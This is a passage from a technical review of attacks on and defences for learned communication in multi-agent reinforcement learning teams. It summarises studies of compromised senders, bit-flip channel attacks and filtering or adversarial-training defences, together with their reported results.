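Recent research on gates still focuses on usefulness. In *When to Communicate*, Kaman (2026) argues that IC3Net's gate is unstable and hard to interpret, and replaces it with a rule that lets two agents communicate only when their estimates of the situation differ by more than a threshold. On the 20-by-20 grid, the best threshold gave 42 per cent success, against 31 per cent for IC3Net. However, Kaman's IC3Net took 75.3 steps on a task where the 2018 version took 52.4, so the comparison may be weak evidence about a well-trained gate. The new rule also relies on each agent's own estimate, which a compromised sender could misreport to keep a channel open.

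Selective communication can also concentrate traffic. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training*, found that in T2MAC, a system that learns which pairs of agents should communicate, 30 per cent of the channels carried nearly 70 per cent of the messages. They train an adversary to block the most important channels and retrain the team against it, which spreads the traffic more evenly. This teaches agents to cope with missing messages, but doesn't directly teach them to distrust the messages they receive.

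### The Gaussian-process filter: do the messages agree?

A receiver can also weight a message by how likely it is to be true. *Gaussian Process Based Message Filtering for Robust Multi-Agent Cooperation* (Mitchell, Blumenkamp and Prorok, 2020) starts from the fact that nearby agents see overlapping parts of the world, so their honest messages should be related.

Each agent compresses its observation into a short list of numbers and sends a mean and a standard deviation for each. The filter models how these lists vary with position using a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which the values at nearby points are correlated. It learns the strength of the correlation from honest data. The receiver then considers three explanations for each message:

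- the sender is truthful, so its message should correlate with those of its neighbours;
- the sender is telling a plausible lie, a message that could be honest somewhere but has no relation to what its neighbours see;
- the sender is telling an implausible lie, which could be anything at all.

Let h be one complete assignment of these explanations to the agents. The receiver computes

P(h | messages, positions) ∝ P(h) × exp(−D(h))

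where P(h) is the prior probability of the assignment and D(h) measures how far the messages are from what the assignment predicts. Its confidence in sender j is the total probability of all the assignments in which j is truthful. The receiver multiplies j's contribution by this confidence, a number between 0 and 1. With nine agents there are 3⁹ = 19,683 assignments, but only 19 if the receiver assumes at most one liar.

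Unlike softmax weights, these confidences do not have to sum to 1, so several honest senders can all keep nearly full influence. An attacker also gains nothing by sending a long signature. To keep its influence, it has to send a message that fits what the others report.

The first test was an image classification task without reinforcement learning. Six agents each saw a 9-by-9-pixel patch of a 32-by-32 image and exchanged one round of messages to decide whether it showed an aeroplane or a car. All of them received one another's messages, as under broadcast. One agent was malicious, and Mitchell and colleagues varied what it knew. A naive attacker was unaware of any filter, a cautious one kept its messages within the normal range, and an omniscient one trained against the filter in use. The table gives accuracy in per cent, where guessing would score 50.

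| Sixth agent | No filter | Each message judged alone | Gaussian-process filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 75.0 | 74.5 | 76.2 |
| Faulty | 74.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| Naive attacker | 50.2 | 73.3 | 75.2 |
| Cautious attacker | 54.9 | – | 73.5 |
| Omniscient attacker | 50.2 | 54.0 | 63.5 |

With no filter to learn about, the omniscient attacker is the same as the naive one. Judging each message alone works against the naive attacker, but the omniscient attacker, which knows about this check, evades it almost completely. Comparing messages with one another makes evasion harder, though the team still loses about 13 points to the omniscient attacker.

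Allowing for too few attackers lowered the filter's accuracy much more than allowing for too many. In a team of eight with two cautious attackers, accuracy was 57.8 per cent when the filter allowed for one attacker and 74.8 per cent when it allowed for two. With one attacker, accuracy was 76.8 per cent when the filter allowed for one and 75.1 per cent when it allowed for three.

The second test did use reinforcement learning. Six agents had to visit every free cell of a 24-by-24 grid. In the runs with an attacker, one of the six tried to cover as many cells as possible itself. After 58 steps, an all-honest team with the filter had covered 70.4 per cent of the free cells. One naive attacker cut coverage to 44.5 per cent without the filter, about the same as moving at random, but only to 64.9 per cent with it. Mitchell and colleagues attribute the remaining loss to the attacker's own actions.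 An attacker trained against the filter cut coverage to 56.5 per cent.

They also tried replacing the sum of messages with a median, which ignored the single extreme report in the CommNet example. Here, an all-honest team using the median covered only 50.9 per cent, not much better than the 45.9 per cent it covered without communicating. When each agent sees something different, the median discards useful honest reports along with the false ones.

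The filter assumes that receivers know the senders' relative positions, that neighbours' observations overlap, and that messages describe observations and travel only one hop. It checks each moment separately, so it cannot detect a sender contradicting its earlier messages. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that no filter that leaves honest teams almost unaffected can catch every attacker, since an attacker can always send something close enough to an honest message. A filter can only limit the damage such a message does. Their results with an omniscient attacker may understate that damage in the coverage task, because the attacker's training penalised messages that differed greatly from honest ones.

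### ADMAC: does the message fit what the receiver knows?

ADMAC, the defence with reliability scores described earlier, compares each message with the receiver's own observation and memory. In *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense*, Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2024) give the example of an agent told that a target is at a spot the agent has already searched. The agent has good reason to doubt the message without consulting other agents.

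Most networks mix incoming messages so thoroughly that turning one down has unpredictable effects. ADMAC keeps them apart until the last step. Each message produces a list of preferences, one number for each possible action, and the receiver adds these lists to its own:

uᵢ = B(hᵢ) + Σⱼ ρᵢⱼ M(oᵢ, mⱼ)

Here B and M are networks that produce preferences, hᵢ is the receiver's memory, oᵢ is its observation, and ρᵢⱼ is the reliability, between 0 and 1, of the message from j. A softmax over uᵢ gives the probability of each action. Yu and colleagues prove that lowering ρᵢⱼ always lowers the probability of the action that the message most strongly recommends.

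Suppose agent 5 must brake or drive on, and its own preferences plus seven honest messages favour braking by 2 in log-odds. It brakes with probability 0.88. If agent 1 sends a false message that favours driving on by 5, the probability of braking drops to 0.05. If agent 5 gives that message a reliability of 0.1, the message's effect shrinks to 0.5 and the probability recovers to 0.82. The reliability score scales the effect without capping it, so a false message that favoured driving on much more strongly could still outweigh the rest.

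The agents first learn the task without attacks. The researchers then mix random and deliberately harmful messages with honest ones and label each by whether it favours the action the receiver would have chosen without interference. A separate network, the reliability estimator, learns from about 300,000 examples to predict this label. The label measures usefulness rather than honesty, so a false message that happens to recommend the right action counts as reliable, while an honest but unhelpful one counts as unreliable.

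Yu and colleagues tested teams of five on three tasks: collecting food from reported coordinates, a 10-by-10 Predator-Prey, and a treasure hunt in which each agent knows where its own treasure is but needs a teammate to collect it. The attacker altered each message with a fixed probability, using one of four methods: adding random noise, picking the worst of ten random messages, calculating a harmful change in one step, or calculating one in five steps. The estimator had not trained on any of these methods, though two resemble the calculated attack it did train on.

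ADMAC teams performed best overall, measured by how few steps they needed to finish. The baseline was TarMAC with no defence. Teams trained under attack did better than TarMAC against strong attacks but slightly worse without attacks. A defence that votes over subsets of messages performed poorly even without an attack, because it discarded information that only one agent had. A hypothetical estimator that made no mistakes beat ADMAC's real one, which suggests that inaccurate scores limit performance and that the method of combining messages is sound.

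Those scores depend on the receiver having relevant information. ADMAC does not compare messages with one another, so the receiver may accept a lie about a place it has never seen, even if three teammates contradict it. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that robustness declines when messages carry unique information, which is also when communication is most valuable. They do not say whether their attacks took the estimator into account, so it is unclear how well ADMAC would withstand an adaptive attacker. Each message also had its own chance of being altered, which is closer to a channel attack than to one persistently compromised sender.

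### Adding a filter to a trained team

More recently, *Retrofitting Multi-Agent Systems for Harsh Communication Environments via Latent Dynamics Prediction* (Hu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) combines the two kinds of check in Herald, a module at each receiver that leaves the trained agents unchanged. Herald predicts what each teammate should send from past messages, scores the actual message against the prediction, and then adjusts the score using what the other teammates sent. If the score is too low, Herald discards the message and uses its own prediction instead.

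The adjustment step uses queries and signatures much as TarMAC does, but limits their length so that no message can get too much weight. If both had length 1 and the score were their unscaled dot product, no message's score could exceed another's by more than 2, and no message among eight could have a weight above 0.51. The step can also give all the messages a low total weight, which a softmax over the messages alone cannot do.

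Song, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards High Semantic Fidelity*, object that defences which identify malicious messages typically need extra communication stages and take more resources to train and deploy. Herald and ADMAC send no extra messages, but both need additional training. Herald needs a separate verifier for each type of attack, and Hu and colleagues tested each verifier on the type it was trained on. In the combat game StarCraft, the verifiers restored much of the performance that a team of six had lost, including at attack rates higher than those in training. None of the attacks was designed to get past the verifier.

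The team could do better without a verifier in one condition, which combined the mildest attack with a channel that was already losing 90 per cent of honest packets. The attack changed only 10 of the 33 fields in each message it replaced and left the other 23 correct, so discarding the message hurt the team more than the false fields did.

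## One compromised sender in three trained teams

An attacker can learn to mislead a team without seeing inside its neural networks. Xue and colleagues showed this in 2022 by training three teams without attacks, then letting an attacker rewrite the outgoing messages of one randomly chosen member. The attacker learned by trial and error which messages lowered the team's reward. The compromised member still chose its actions using its old policy, so any drop in reward had to start with its messages.

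### How the attacker learns

At each step, a small neural network takes in what the compromised agent has seen and done, the combined message it has received, and the honest message it was about to send. The network outputs the centre of a bell-shaped distribution, and the attacker draws its false vector from that distribution. It trains with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method that limits how much a policy changes in one update. In outline, the attacker maximises

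−E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] − α E[(m − m′)²]

where r is the team's reward, m the honest message and m′ the message actually sent. The second term is the penalty for straying from the honest message, but with α set to 0.001 it seems to have hidden little. When Xue and colleagues compared messages from one StarCraft battle, the false ones looked quite different from the originals.

### What happened to the three teams

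The targets were CommNet, which averages messages; TarMAC, which weights them by relevance; and NDQ, which trains agents to broadcast short messages that inform the choice of action.

The CommNet team played a version of Predator-Prey in which three predators hunt six moving prey on a 7-by-7 grid. To catch a prey, at least two predators must try at the same moment, and each catch earns the team a reward of 10. In a harder version, each failed attempt subtracts 0.5 from the reward. The TarMAC team controlled cars at junctions. The NDQ team fought two StarCraft battles that depend on communication. In one, three exploding units called Banelings have just enough power to destroy their target if they all strike together. In the other, a scout called an Overseer can see the enemy and must tell two fighting units, called Roaches, where to go.

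The table gives the total reward per episode for CommNet and the percentage of successful runs or battles won for the other two teams. The ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals from five training runs. The last column shows results with a filter described below.

| System and task | Team size | No attack | Attack | Attack with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommNet, failed catches free | 3 | about 38 | 23 | close to no attack |
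| CommNet, failed catches penalised | 3 | about 30 | 20 | close to no attack |
| TarMAC, one junction | up to 5 | 99.9 ± 0.1 | 87.2 ± 4.7 | 96.4 ± 1.4 |
| TarMAC, four junctions | up to 20 | 94.9 ± 0.2 | 88.75 ± 7.3 | 93.2 ± 8.1 |
| NDQ, Banelings | 3 | – | sharp fall | about 60 |
| NDQ, Overseer and Roaches | 3 | – | sharp fall | about 55 |

CommNet's return fell by 40 per cent in the easier version and 33 per cent in the harder one. The unattacked values in the table were calculated from those percentages. TarMAC clearly did worse under attack on the single junction, but on four junctions its interval under attack, about 81 to 96 per cent, includes the unattacked result.

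At the start of training, when the attacker's messages were still random, CommNet's return barely changed. Xue and colleagues conclude that random noise does little to disrupt coordination. Their evidence comes from only one noisy sender in a team of three, and later experiments with a harsher kind of randomness gave a different result.

### Why the drops do not rank the protocols

The experiments can't show that TarMAC's weights protect a team better than CommNet's average, because CommNet may have lost more due to its smaller team. With three predators, each honest agent averages two messages, so the false one has a weight of 1/2. In the team of nine, its weight would be 1/8. Among twenty TarMAC cars with equal weights, each including its own message, it would be 1/20.

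The measures also differ, so a 40 per cent fall in prey caught cannot be compared directly with a 13-point fall in safe crossings. TarMAC's result on the single junction looks much worse when measured by failures, since unsuccessful runs rose from about one in 1,000 to one in eight.

The CommNet drops of 40 and 33 per cent also depend partly on when Xue and colleagues stopped training the attacker. They froze it once the return reached preset thresholds of 23 and 20, and longer training might have done more damage. The tasks also differ in how much the agents need one another's messages. A car that sees the cells around it can avoid some collisions whatever messages it receives, but a Roach that cannot see the enemy depends on the Overseer.

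All three systems broadcast, so a false message could reach every honest agent in the first round. (Xue and colleagues classify TarMAC as local communication, but they describe each agent as broadcasting.) The experiments show that broadcast teams with quite different ways of combining messages are vulnerable, but they do not test whether sending each message to fewer agents would have helped.

### Detecting a false message and repairing it

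The defence of Xue and colleagues checks each message and repairs those it flags before the protocol combines them all. A detector looks at each message separately and outputs the probability that it needs repair. The defence then makes a random draw with that probability, and if the draw flags the message, a second network, the reconstructor, replaces it with an estimate of the original.

The attacker keeps sending false messages while the filter trains, but it no longer learns. The detector learns from the team's reward and from labels showing which messages were false. The reconstructor learns to turn each false message back into the honest one. It also trains on honest messages, which it should leave unchanged, to reduce the harm when the detector wrongly flags one.

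Those mistakes could be frequent in a team of nine. Suppose agent 1 reports a position that is wrong by 80 metres, which shifts every honest agent's average by 10 metres. If the detector flags this message nine times in ten and the reconstructor removes 90 per cent of the error, the shift falls to 1 metre in nine steps out of ten and stays at 10 metres in the rest. If the detector also flags 5 per cent of honest messages, it will flag at least one of the eight honest senders in about a third of all steps.

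Where the table's figures allow a comparison, the filter restored most of the performance the teams had lost. In one Baneling battle, the false message changed one honest agent's preferred action, and the repaired message changed it back.

Both stages seem to matter. The teams recovered poorly when Xue and colleagues replaced the reconstructor with a generator of random messages, or the detector with a random choice of sender. But random messages are a weak baseline, and dropping flagged messages would have been a better test of whether reconstruction is worth adding.

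The design judges each message alone, and in Mitchell and colleagues' image experiments, that kind of check failed almost completely against an attacker that knew about it. The reconstructor also works only from the corrupted message. It can succeed if that message still carries traces of the true one, or if the attacker distorts messages in a regular way that a network can learn to undo. It could not recover a message that the attacker had replaced with something unrelated.

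### When the attacker adapts

Xue and colleagues then froze the filter and let the attacker train again. CommNet's return fell by about 30 per cent in the easier version of Predator-Prey and 20 per cent in the harder one, and NDQ's win rates also dropped significantly. CommNet's losses were smaller than the original 40 and 33 per cent, but the first attack stopped at preset thresholds, so the difference does not show that the filter still reduced the damage.

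Retraining the filter against the new attacker would only invite a third attack. Xue and colleagues instead treat the contest as a zero-sum game, in which whatever the attacker gains the defender loses, and look for a mixture of filters that does well against the worst attack. Suppose there are two filters and two attacks, and the team's returns are as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | Attack X | Attack Y |
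|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 40 | 24 |
| Filter B | 28 | 36 |

Against an attacker that knows which filter the team uses, the team can expect 24 if it always uses filter A and 28 if it always uses B. If it uses A a third of the time and B the rest, it averages 32 against either attack. The attacker's best mixture is to choose X and Y equally often, which also holds the team to an average of 32. These mixtures form a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither side can gain by changing its own mixture alone.

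The full method, ℜ-MACRL, starts with a few policies on each side and computes an equilibrium. It then trains a new attacker against the defender's mixture and a new filter against the attacker's mixture, adds both to the table, and repeats the process until the new policies bring no improvement or it reaches a set number of repetitions. The defender ends up with a mixture of filters trained against a population of attackers.

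Compared with a single filter, the mixture raised the expected return in all six settings:

| Setting | Single filter | Mixture | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommNet, failed catches free | 40.74 | 41.75 | 2% |
| CommNet, failed catches penalised | 31.91 | 35.38 | 11% |
| TarMAC, one junction | −4.24 | −4.08 | 4% |
| TarMAC, four junctions | −9.80 | −9.33 | 5% |
| NDQ, Banelings | 11.32 | 12.36 | 9% |
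| NDQ, Overseer and Roaches | 16.33 | 17.70 | 8% |

For TarMAC, the gain is the reduction in the team's losses. These gains are consistent but modest compared with the 20 to 30 per cent loss that an adaptive attacker caused against a fixed filter. Both CommNet figures for the single filter are higher than the unattacked returns implied by the first experiment, so the two sets of results are not on the same scale. They therefore can't be used to work out how much of that loss the mixture prevents.

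Attacks on slightly larger NDQ teams succeeded after less training when there were two compromised senders that did not coordinate. The filter still restored cooperation but took much longer to learn. The mixture's advantage shrank to 2 per cent in the Baneling battle, where the confidence intervals just overlap. It stayed at 8 per cent in the Overseer battle, where the intervals are only just separate.

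### How the filter did in later tests

In 2025, Ma and colleagues used ℜ-MACRL as a baseline for DMAC, their method of retraining a team while an adversary blocks its busiest channels. They tested T2MAC, which learns its communication links, against a learned attack trained to minimise the victims' reward and a random attack that sent arbitrary messages within the valid range. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

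| Task (team size) | No attack | Random attack | Learned attack | Learned attack, with ℜ-MACRL | Learned attack, with DMAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft (9) | 81.2 | 32.1 | 27.8 | 33.2 | 60.4 |
| Navigation (7) | 87.4 | 37.7 | 30.1 | 39.8 | 62.7 |
| Traffic (10) | 91.7 | 43.6 | 45.8 | 47.4 | 70.4 |
| Predator-Prey (8) | 88.6 | 39.1 | 37.9 | 38.2 | 66.3 |

ℜ-MACRL recovered between 1 and 17 per cent of the performance lost to the learned attack, while DMAC recovered more than half. Ma and colleagues had an interest in DMAC's success, but the gap is large and appears in every task. The random attack did slightly more harm than the learned one in the traffic task and almost as much in the others. This differs from the CommNet result, probably in large part because an arbitrary but valid message can carry a definite false meaning, while noise added to an honest message may leave its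 meaning intact. The two experiments also differ in their systems and tasks.

Without an attack, ℜ-MACRL slightly lowered performance in every task (from 81.2 to 80.9 per cent in StarCraft), which Ma and colleagues attribute to the filter altering correct messages. Herald, the module that predicts what each teammate should send, is designed to avoid this drop. According to Hu and colleagues, it forwards every message unchanged when the channel has no losses or attacks.

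Other recent work looks for malicious agents instead of malicious messages. *BARD-MARL* (2026) ranks agents by how unusual they look over recorded runs of a trained traffic-light team. On a 5-by-5 grid where 10 per cent of the agents had flipped observations, the detector ranked a random faulty agent above a random honest one 84.3 per cent of the time. A detector like this can use evidence that no single message contains, but only after observing the agent for a while.

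### Training the team against many attackers

A filter leaves the team's policies unchanged. In *Communication-robust multi-agent learning by adaptable auxiliary multi-agent adversary generation*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024) instead retrained the team against a changing population of attackers. Their method, MA3C, assumes an attacker far more powerful than one compromised sender. This attacker can change every message on every channel, each in a different way, and the only limit is on the size of each change.

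In a team of nine, such an attacker has 72 messages to alter. If each contains ten numbers, it must choose 720 numbers at every step, which is hard to learn. Yuan and colleagues divide the work among nine cooperating attackers, one for each sender. Each sees only what its sender sees and chooses the 80 numbers that distort that sender's eight messages. In two tasks, these attackers did more damage than a single attacker that controlled all the messages.

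Training against one attacker can teach a team to resist only that attacker. MA3C therefore trains the team against a population of 20 attackers, choosing one at random for each episode. A network summarises how the team behaves under each attack, and MA3C uses these summaries to judge how different the attackers are. A new attacker replaces the oldest one if its effects differ enough from those of its closest match in the population. Otherwise, only the stronger of the new attacker and its match stays.

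In the Overseer battle, which Xue and colleagues had also used, the population of attackers learned several ways to win. One attacker left a Roach wandering while its partner fought alone. Another sent a false enemy position that drew both Roaches to the wrong place. A third kept the team's units inactive during the fight.

Training against these varied attacks worked better than training on noise. Teams trained on random noise coped well with random noise, but their success rate fell by 87 percentage points against newly trained attackers in Hallway, a task in which agents must reach a target simultaneously. In a game where three agents must gather at gold that only one of them can see, new attackers reduced the MA3C team's performance by 7 per cent. The loss was 21 per cent without the rule that keeps the population diverse, and 19 per cent with a simpler network for summarising behaviour.

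A population of only five attackers worked well in the gold game, but untrained attackers were of little use. The protection weakened as Yuan and colleagues allowed larger changes than the team had met in training. The extra attackers also increase the computation needed for training.

### Flipping a few bits in robot messages

The attackers that Xue and colleagues designed needed access to the team's reward and many practice runs with the team. Wu, Ye and colleagues objected in *Hijacking Robot Teams Through Adversarial Communication* (2023) that anyone watching the team would notice such practice. Their attacker learns entirely from recordings of what the agents saw, sent and did. It then carries out a channel attack, flipping bits in 16-bit messages.

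The attacker first trains a model to imitate each agent, using the recordings. It has no access to the team's reward, so it assumes that the agents' usual actions are good for them and scores situations by how unlikely the agents' actions are under these models. It then learns which bits to flip to push the models towards unlikely actions, with a penalty for each flip, and uses the same flips on the real team.

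In one task, two robots that could not see the prey depended on three teammates that could, and each received 48 bits from them. At its most efficient, the attacker flipped 7.5 per cent of the bits, or three to four out of 48. Flipping the same number at random did much less harm in all three simulated tasks. When the predators could also see nearby prey, random flips did little harm, however many there were, but the flips the attacker had learned to make still led the predators away.

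The attack also worked on small physical robots. In the capture task, the average reward was −0.71 under learned flips and −0.18 under random ones. In another task, a listener had to reach a coloured target named by a speaker. It did so about a third of the time under random flips and never under learned ones. Each figure comes from three episodes. Wu and colleagues summarise the physical results as a 201 per cent lower reward than under random flips, but the percentage means little because the random-flip reward in one task was almost zero (0.02).

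Short binary messages, as in DIAL, stop an attacker from sending enormous values, but changing the right few bits can still reverse a message's meaning. Wu and colleagues suggest adding a parity bit, which records whether the number of ones is odd or even. This would catch one flipped bit but not two, and an attacker on the channel could flip the parity bit as well.

### Messages built to survive corruption

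In October 2026, Song and colleagues instead changed how agents write their messages. Their system, Herm, uses hyperdimensional computing, which represents each concept by a long list of random numbers called a hypervector. Two hypervectors nearly always have little similarity. With 256 entries, their similarity typically falls within about 0.06 of zero on a scale from −1 to 1.

Two operations combine hypervectors. Binding, written ⊗, mixes two of them into a third that resembles neither, and a reverse operation approximately undoes it. Bundling adds hypervectors together, and the sum still resembles each of its parts. A predator that sees a prey in column 3, row 7 could then send

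prey ⊗ (column ⊗ 3 + row ⊗ 7)

and add similar terms for anything else it sees. To read the column, a receiver unbinds "prey" and "column" and looks up which number's hypervector is closest to what remains. Because every fact is spread across all 256 entries, noise in some of them need not change which number comes closest.

Song and colleagues tested Herm with random noise and with changes calculated to alter the agents' actions. In a four-agent version of Hallway, the strongest one-step attack reduced Herm's success rate from 100 to 92.7 per cent, while that of CroMAC, an earlier system designed for robustness, fell from 99.3 per cent to zero. Herm was much less robust in StarCraft. In one battle its score fell from 79.0 to 25.1, still higher than its rivals' scores, but it came second under some attacks that refined the change over five steps. Song and colleagues suggest that such attacks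 work because only one simple network lies between the incoming messages and the agent's decision process, which makes harmful changes easy to calculate.

Hypervectors may explain less of this robustness than they seem to. Song and colleagues also tested a version of Herm that differed only in using ordinary learned messages instead of hypervectors. On a large food-collecting map, the strongest random noise cut Herm's score from 96.1 to 81.8 and the other version's from 74.3 to 60.3. Both lost about 14 points, as they did on a smaller map. Hypervectors improved the team's overall performance but didn't reduce the number of points lost to noise.

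In another test, the same format did protect against noise. MAIC, a system whose agents send one another lists of numbers as action advice, fell from 100 to 20 per cent in Hallway under the strongest noise. When the same trained agents sent those lists as hypervectors with 1,024 entries, they stayed at 100 per cent. The results probably differ because MAIC's receivers decoded each hypervector to the nearest valid digits, which discards the noise, while Herm's agents pass the noisy hypervector straight into a network. However, in a team of nine, one round of broadcast would deliver about 74,000 numbers, roughly twenty times as many as CommNet's agents exchanged with hidden states of 50 numbers. The conversion also lowered MAIC's noise-free score in the StarCraft battle from 78.8 to 70.6.

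All these tests corrupted honest messages in transit. A compromised sender can instead encode a false position as accurately as a true one, and the receiver will decode it without error. But because the decoded message is a definite claim, such as that the prey is in column 3, the receiver can still compare it with what it has seen or what other teammates report.

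## Messages through a hub, and learned channels that act like one

A hub combines messages for the whole team, whereas in a broadcast team each agent combines the messages it receives. Eight of the 32 systems in the 2022 survey by Zhu and colleagues use a hub. In six of those eight, the hub prepares a separate message for each agent, so it can send each one only the information it needs.

### What three hubs compute

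*HAMMER* (Gupta, Srinivasaraghavan and colleagues, 2021) uses a warehouse full of simple robots that cannot talk to one another as its motivating example. A more powerful central agent, the hub, receives all their observations and actions and sends each robot a private message. The messages are only advice, because the robots still choose their own actions.

In one test, three agents had to cover three landmarks without colliding. The hub took in 54 numbers and sent each agent one, and these agents did better than agents that learned without messages. Agents given all 54 numbers did much worse than those using the hub, so the hub's selection was itself useful. The hub helped a great deal when it was trained by backpropagation from the agents' networks, but only slightly when it learned by trial and error from the agents' rewards.

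IMAC (Informative Multi-Agent Communication) addresses limited bandwidth. Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Efficient Multi-agent Communication*, call its hub a scheduler. It receives all the messages and returns cᵢ = fᵢ(m₁, …, m₉) to agent i, where fᵢ is a learned function that reweights them. To keep messages short, training maximises

expected reward − β I(xᵢ; mᵢ)

where xᵢ is what agent i has observed and received, and I measures how much the message reveals about it. A larger β forces more compression. Because I is hard to calculate, the training penalises messages for departing from a fixed bell curve instead. The scheduler's replies can face the same kind of penalty.

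IMAC learned faster than TarMAC and two systems that save bandwidth by limiting which agents can send messages, in navigation tasks with 3, 5 and 10 agents. However, *CGIBNet* (2021) points out that IMAC's scheduler stays connected to every agent, so IMAC shrinks the messages without reducing the number of channels.

MAGIC can close channels too. Niu, Paleja and Gombolay (2021), in *Multi-Agent Graph-Attention Communication and Teaming*, divide the work between a scheduler, which decides who hears whom, and a message processor, which combines the messages. For each round, the scheduler sets gᵢⱼ to 1 if agent i should receive agent j's message and to 0 otherwise. The processor then computes

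wᵢⱼ = gᵢⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₗ gᵢₗ exp(sᵢₗ)

where sᵢⱼ is a score calculated from the two agents' messages. These weights resemble TarMAC's, except that they can be exactly zero.

In a football task with three attackers against a defender and a goalkeeper, MAGIC scored in 98.2 per cent of attempts, compared with 91.0 per cent without the scheduler and 59.2 per cent for CommNet. The attackers could already see everything relevant, so the scheduler probably helped by removing distracting messages. In a traffic task with up to 20 cars, Niu and colleagues left every link open, so the scheduler played no part, and MAGIC still succeeded in 98.0 per cent of runs, compared with 66.7 per cent for CommNet.

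### Why designers accept a hub

With a hub, each agent needs only one link and does not have to work out how to combine messages. This suits teams of cheap robots, since only the hub needs much computing power. The hub also receives information from the whole team at once. Cuzin-Rambaud and colleagues note that when agents build their own pictures of the team from a single exchange, one agent's picture of a teammate may differ from that teammate's picture of itself. A hub avoids such mismatches, but its input grows with every agent added, which makes large teams harder to handle.

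Jiang and Lu (2018), in *Learning Attentional Communication for Multi-Agent Cooperation*, argue that agents in a large team cannot pick out the useful part of what everyone shares. Their system, ATOC, therefore forms small temporary groups. Every 15 steps, each agent decides whether to start a group and, if so, invites a limited number of agents it can see. A recurrent network serves as each group's hub, combining the members' internal states and returning a result to each of them. Jiang and Lu tested ATOC with 50 agents.

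An agent that belongs to two groups carries information from the group that communicates first to the other. Suppose agents 1 to 4 form one group, agents 4 to 7 form another, and agent 4 takes part in the first group's exchange before the second's. A false message from agent 1 can affect agents 2, 3 and 4 directly and agents 5, 6 and 7 through agent 4. A false message from agent 7 can affect only agents 4, 5 and 6, because the first group has already finished its exchange.

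In LSC (Learning Structured Communication), another system in the survey by Cuzin-Rambaud and colleagues, the agents elect leaders that act as hubs. Each agent computes a score from what it observes, and an agent with no leader in range becomes one if its score is higher than its neighbours'. The other agents communicate only with leaders. An attacker who could inflate a compromised agent's score might therefore get that agent elected as a hub.

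### False messages into and out of the hub

These systems were built to improve cooperation, and the papers that introduced HAMMER, IMAC and MAGIC do not measure robustness to attack. But the way each hub computes its replies shows where a false message could do harm.

The hub combines a false message from an ordinary member with everyone else's messages before any agent receives it. If the hub averages nine messages, an error of δ in one of them reaches all eight honest agents as δ/9, whereas an error of δ that the hub adds to its replies reaches them in full. Learned hubs weight messages less evenly, so a compromised sender may be able to write a message that gets a high weight, as it can in TarMAC.

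A false message can do damage in a second way through MAGIC's scheduler, which blends each agent's message with the others' before it sets any links. Agent 1's message can therefore affect whether agent 9 receives agent 2's message, even if the scheduler links no agent to agent 1. A false message might cut off the one agent that has seen the prey without putting any false content into another agent's input.

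A compromised hub is worse than a compromised agent, partly because its messages arrive without being mixed with others. If the hub normally sends private messages, it can also send each agent a different false message. Agents with no direct links to each other cannot compare what they received, so they can check a message only against their own observations and memory.

Agents trained with an honest hub learn to rely on it, probably most when they see little. Gupta and colleagues found that the version of HAMMER with less restricted messages did best when agents couldn't see one another, and suspect that the agents had come to depend more on the hub. In another HAMMER experiment, agents that received random messages throughout training did only slightly worse than agents that received none. But those agents had time to learn that the messages were useless, so the result doesn't show that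 agents who rely on an honest hub would cope if its messages became unreliable.

The effect of a channel attack depends on the direction of the link. Altering agent 1's message on its way to the hub has the same effect as compromising agent 1 as a sender. Altering the hub's reply to agent 5 affects only agent 5 at first, but the change reaches it undiluted. Some systems avoid both problems by using a hub only during training, so there is no hub to attack after deployment.

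### Checking messages at the hub

The hub is also a convenient place to catch false messages, because it holds all the messages separately before combining them. A check that compares messages, such as the Gaussian-process filter, would have to run at every receiver in a broadcast team but only once at a hub. A Byzantine sender also can't send different messages to different teammates, because it sends a single message to the hub.

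During training, one of IMAC's layers records the mean and variance of the messages, and when the agents act, it clips messages to reduce their variance. Wang and colleagues added this layer to simulate limited bandwidth, but a hub could also use the recorded statistics for security, by setting a cap on message values. The cap would limit how far one extreme value could move the hub's replies.

A cap does not stop a false message that stays within the normal range. To detect one, the hub would have to compare it with what other agents report or with what the sender reported earlier. If the hub wrongly rejected an honest message, the whole team would lose it. None of these checks helps if the attacker controls the hub, so agents would still need their own way of checking its replies.

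### How a team can come to depend on a few channels

Even without a hub, a team can come to rely on a few channels, because training can settle on those that work well and leave the others largely unused. If those few fail, the agents have little practice in doing without them. DMAC, the retraining method of Ma and colleagues, is motivated by this problem. They studied T2MAC, which estimates how strong and relevant each link is, and I2C, in which each agent decides whom to contact by estimating how much the other agent affects its own choices.

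Traffic may be less concentrated than the headline figure for T2MAC, which is that 30 per cent of channels carry nearly 70 per cent of the traffic. In StarCraft, the busiest channel had a frequency of 47.3 and the average channel 28.6. Even if the top 30 per cent had all been as busy as the busiest one, they would have carried only half the traffic (0.3 × 47.3/28.6). The same calculation gives at most 55 per cent in Predator-Prey, so the 70 per cent figure may come from another task.

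Busy channels also do not necessarily meet at one agent. In a team of nine, 30 per cent of the 36 pairs is about 11. Eight of those 11 could involve agent 5, making it effectively a hub, or the 11 could be spread across the team, with two or three involving each agent. An attacker who compromised agent 5 could seriously disrupt the team in the first case, but would have no such obvious target in the second.

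### Finding and closing the critical channels

DMAC trains an adversary to find the channels that matter most. The adversary has one decision-maker for each pair of agents, so it has 36 for the nine-agent StarCraft team. At every step, each decision-maker either leaves its channel open or masks it, which blocks messages in both directions. The agents' action policies stay fixed while the adversary learns.

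Each decision-maker sees what its two agents observe, along with a summary of their surroundings. The summary adds an agent's own properties, such as position, speed and health, to the average of its neighbours' properties, each divided by distance to give closer agents more weight. This helps the adversary recognise when a channel is important, for example because two units are fighting side by side.

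The adversary's reward is

1 / (Σₜ γᵗ (w₁rₜ + w₂kₜ) + ξ)

where rₜ is the team's reward at step t, kₜ is the number of masked channels, w₁ and w₂ set how much each counts, and ξ is a small number that prevents division by zero. The adversary does best when the team earns little and few channels are masked. Without the second term, it could simply mask everything and learn nothing about which channels matter.

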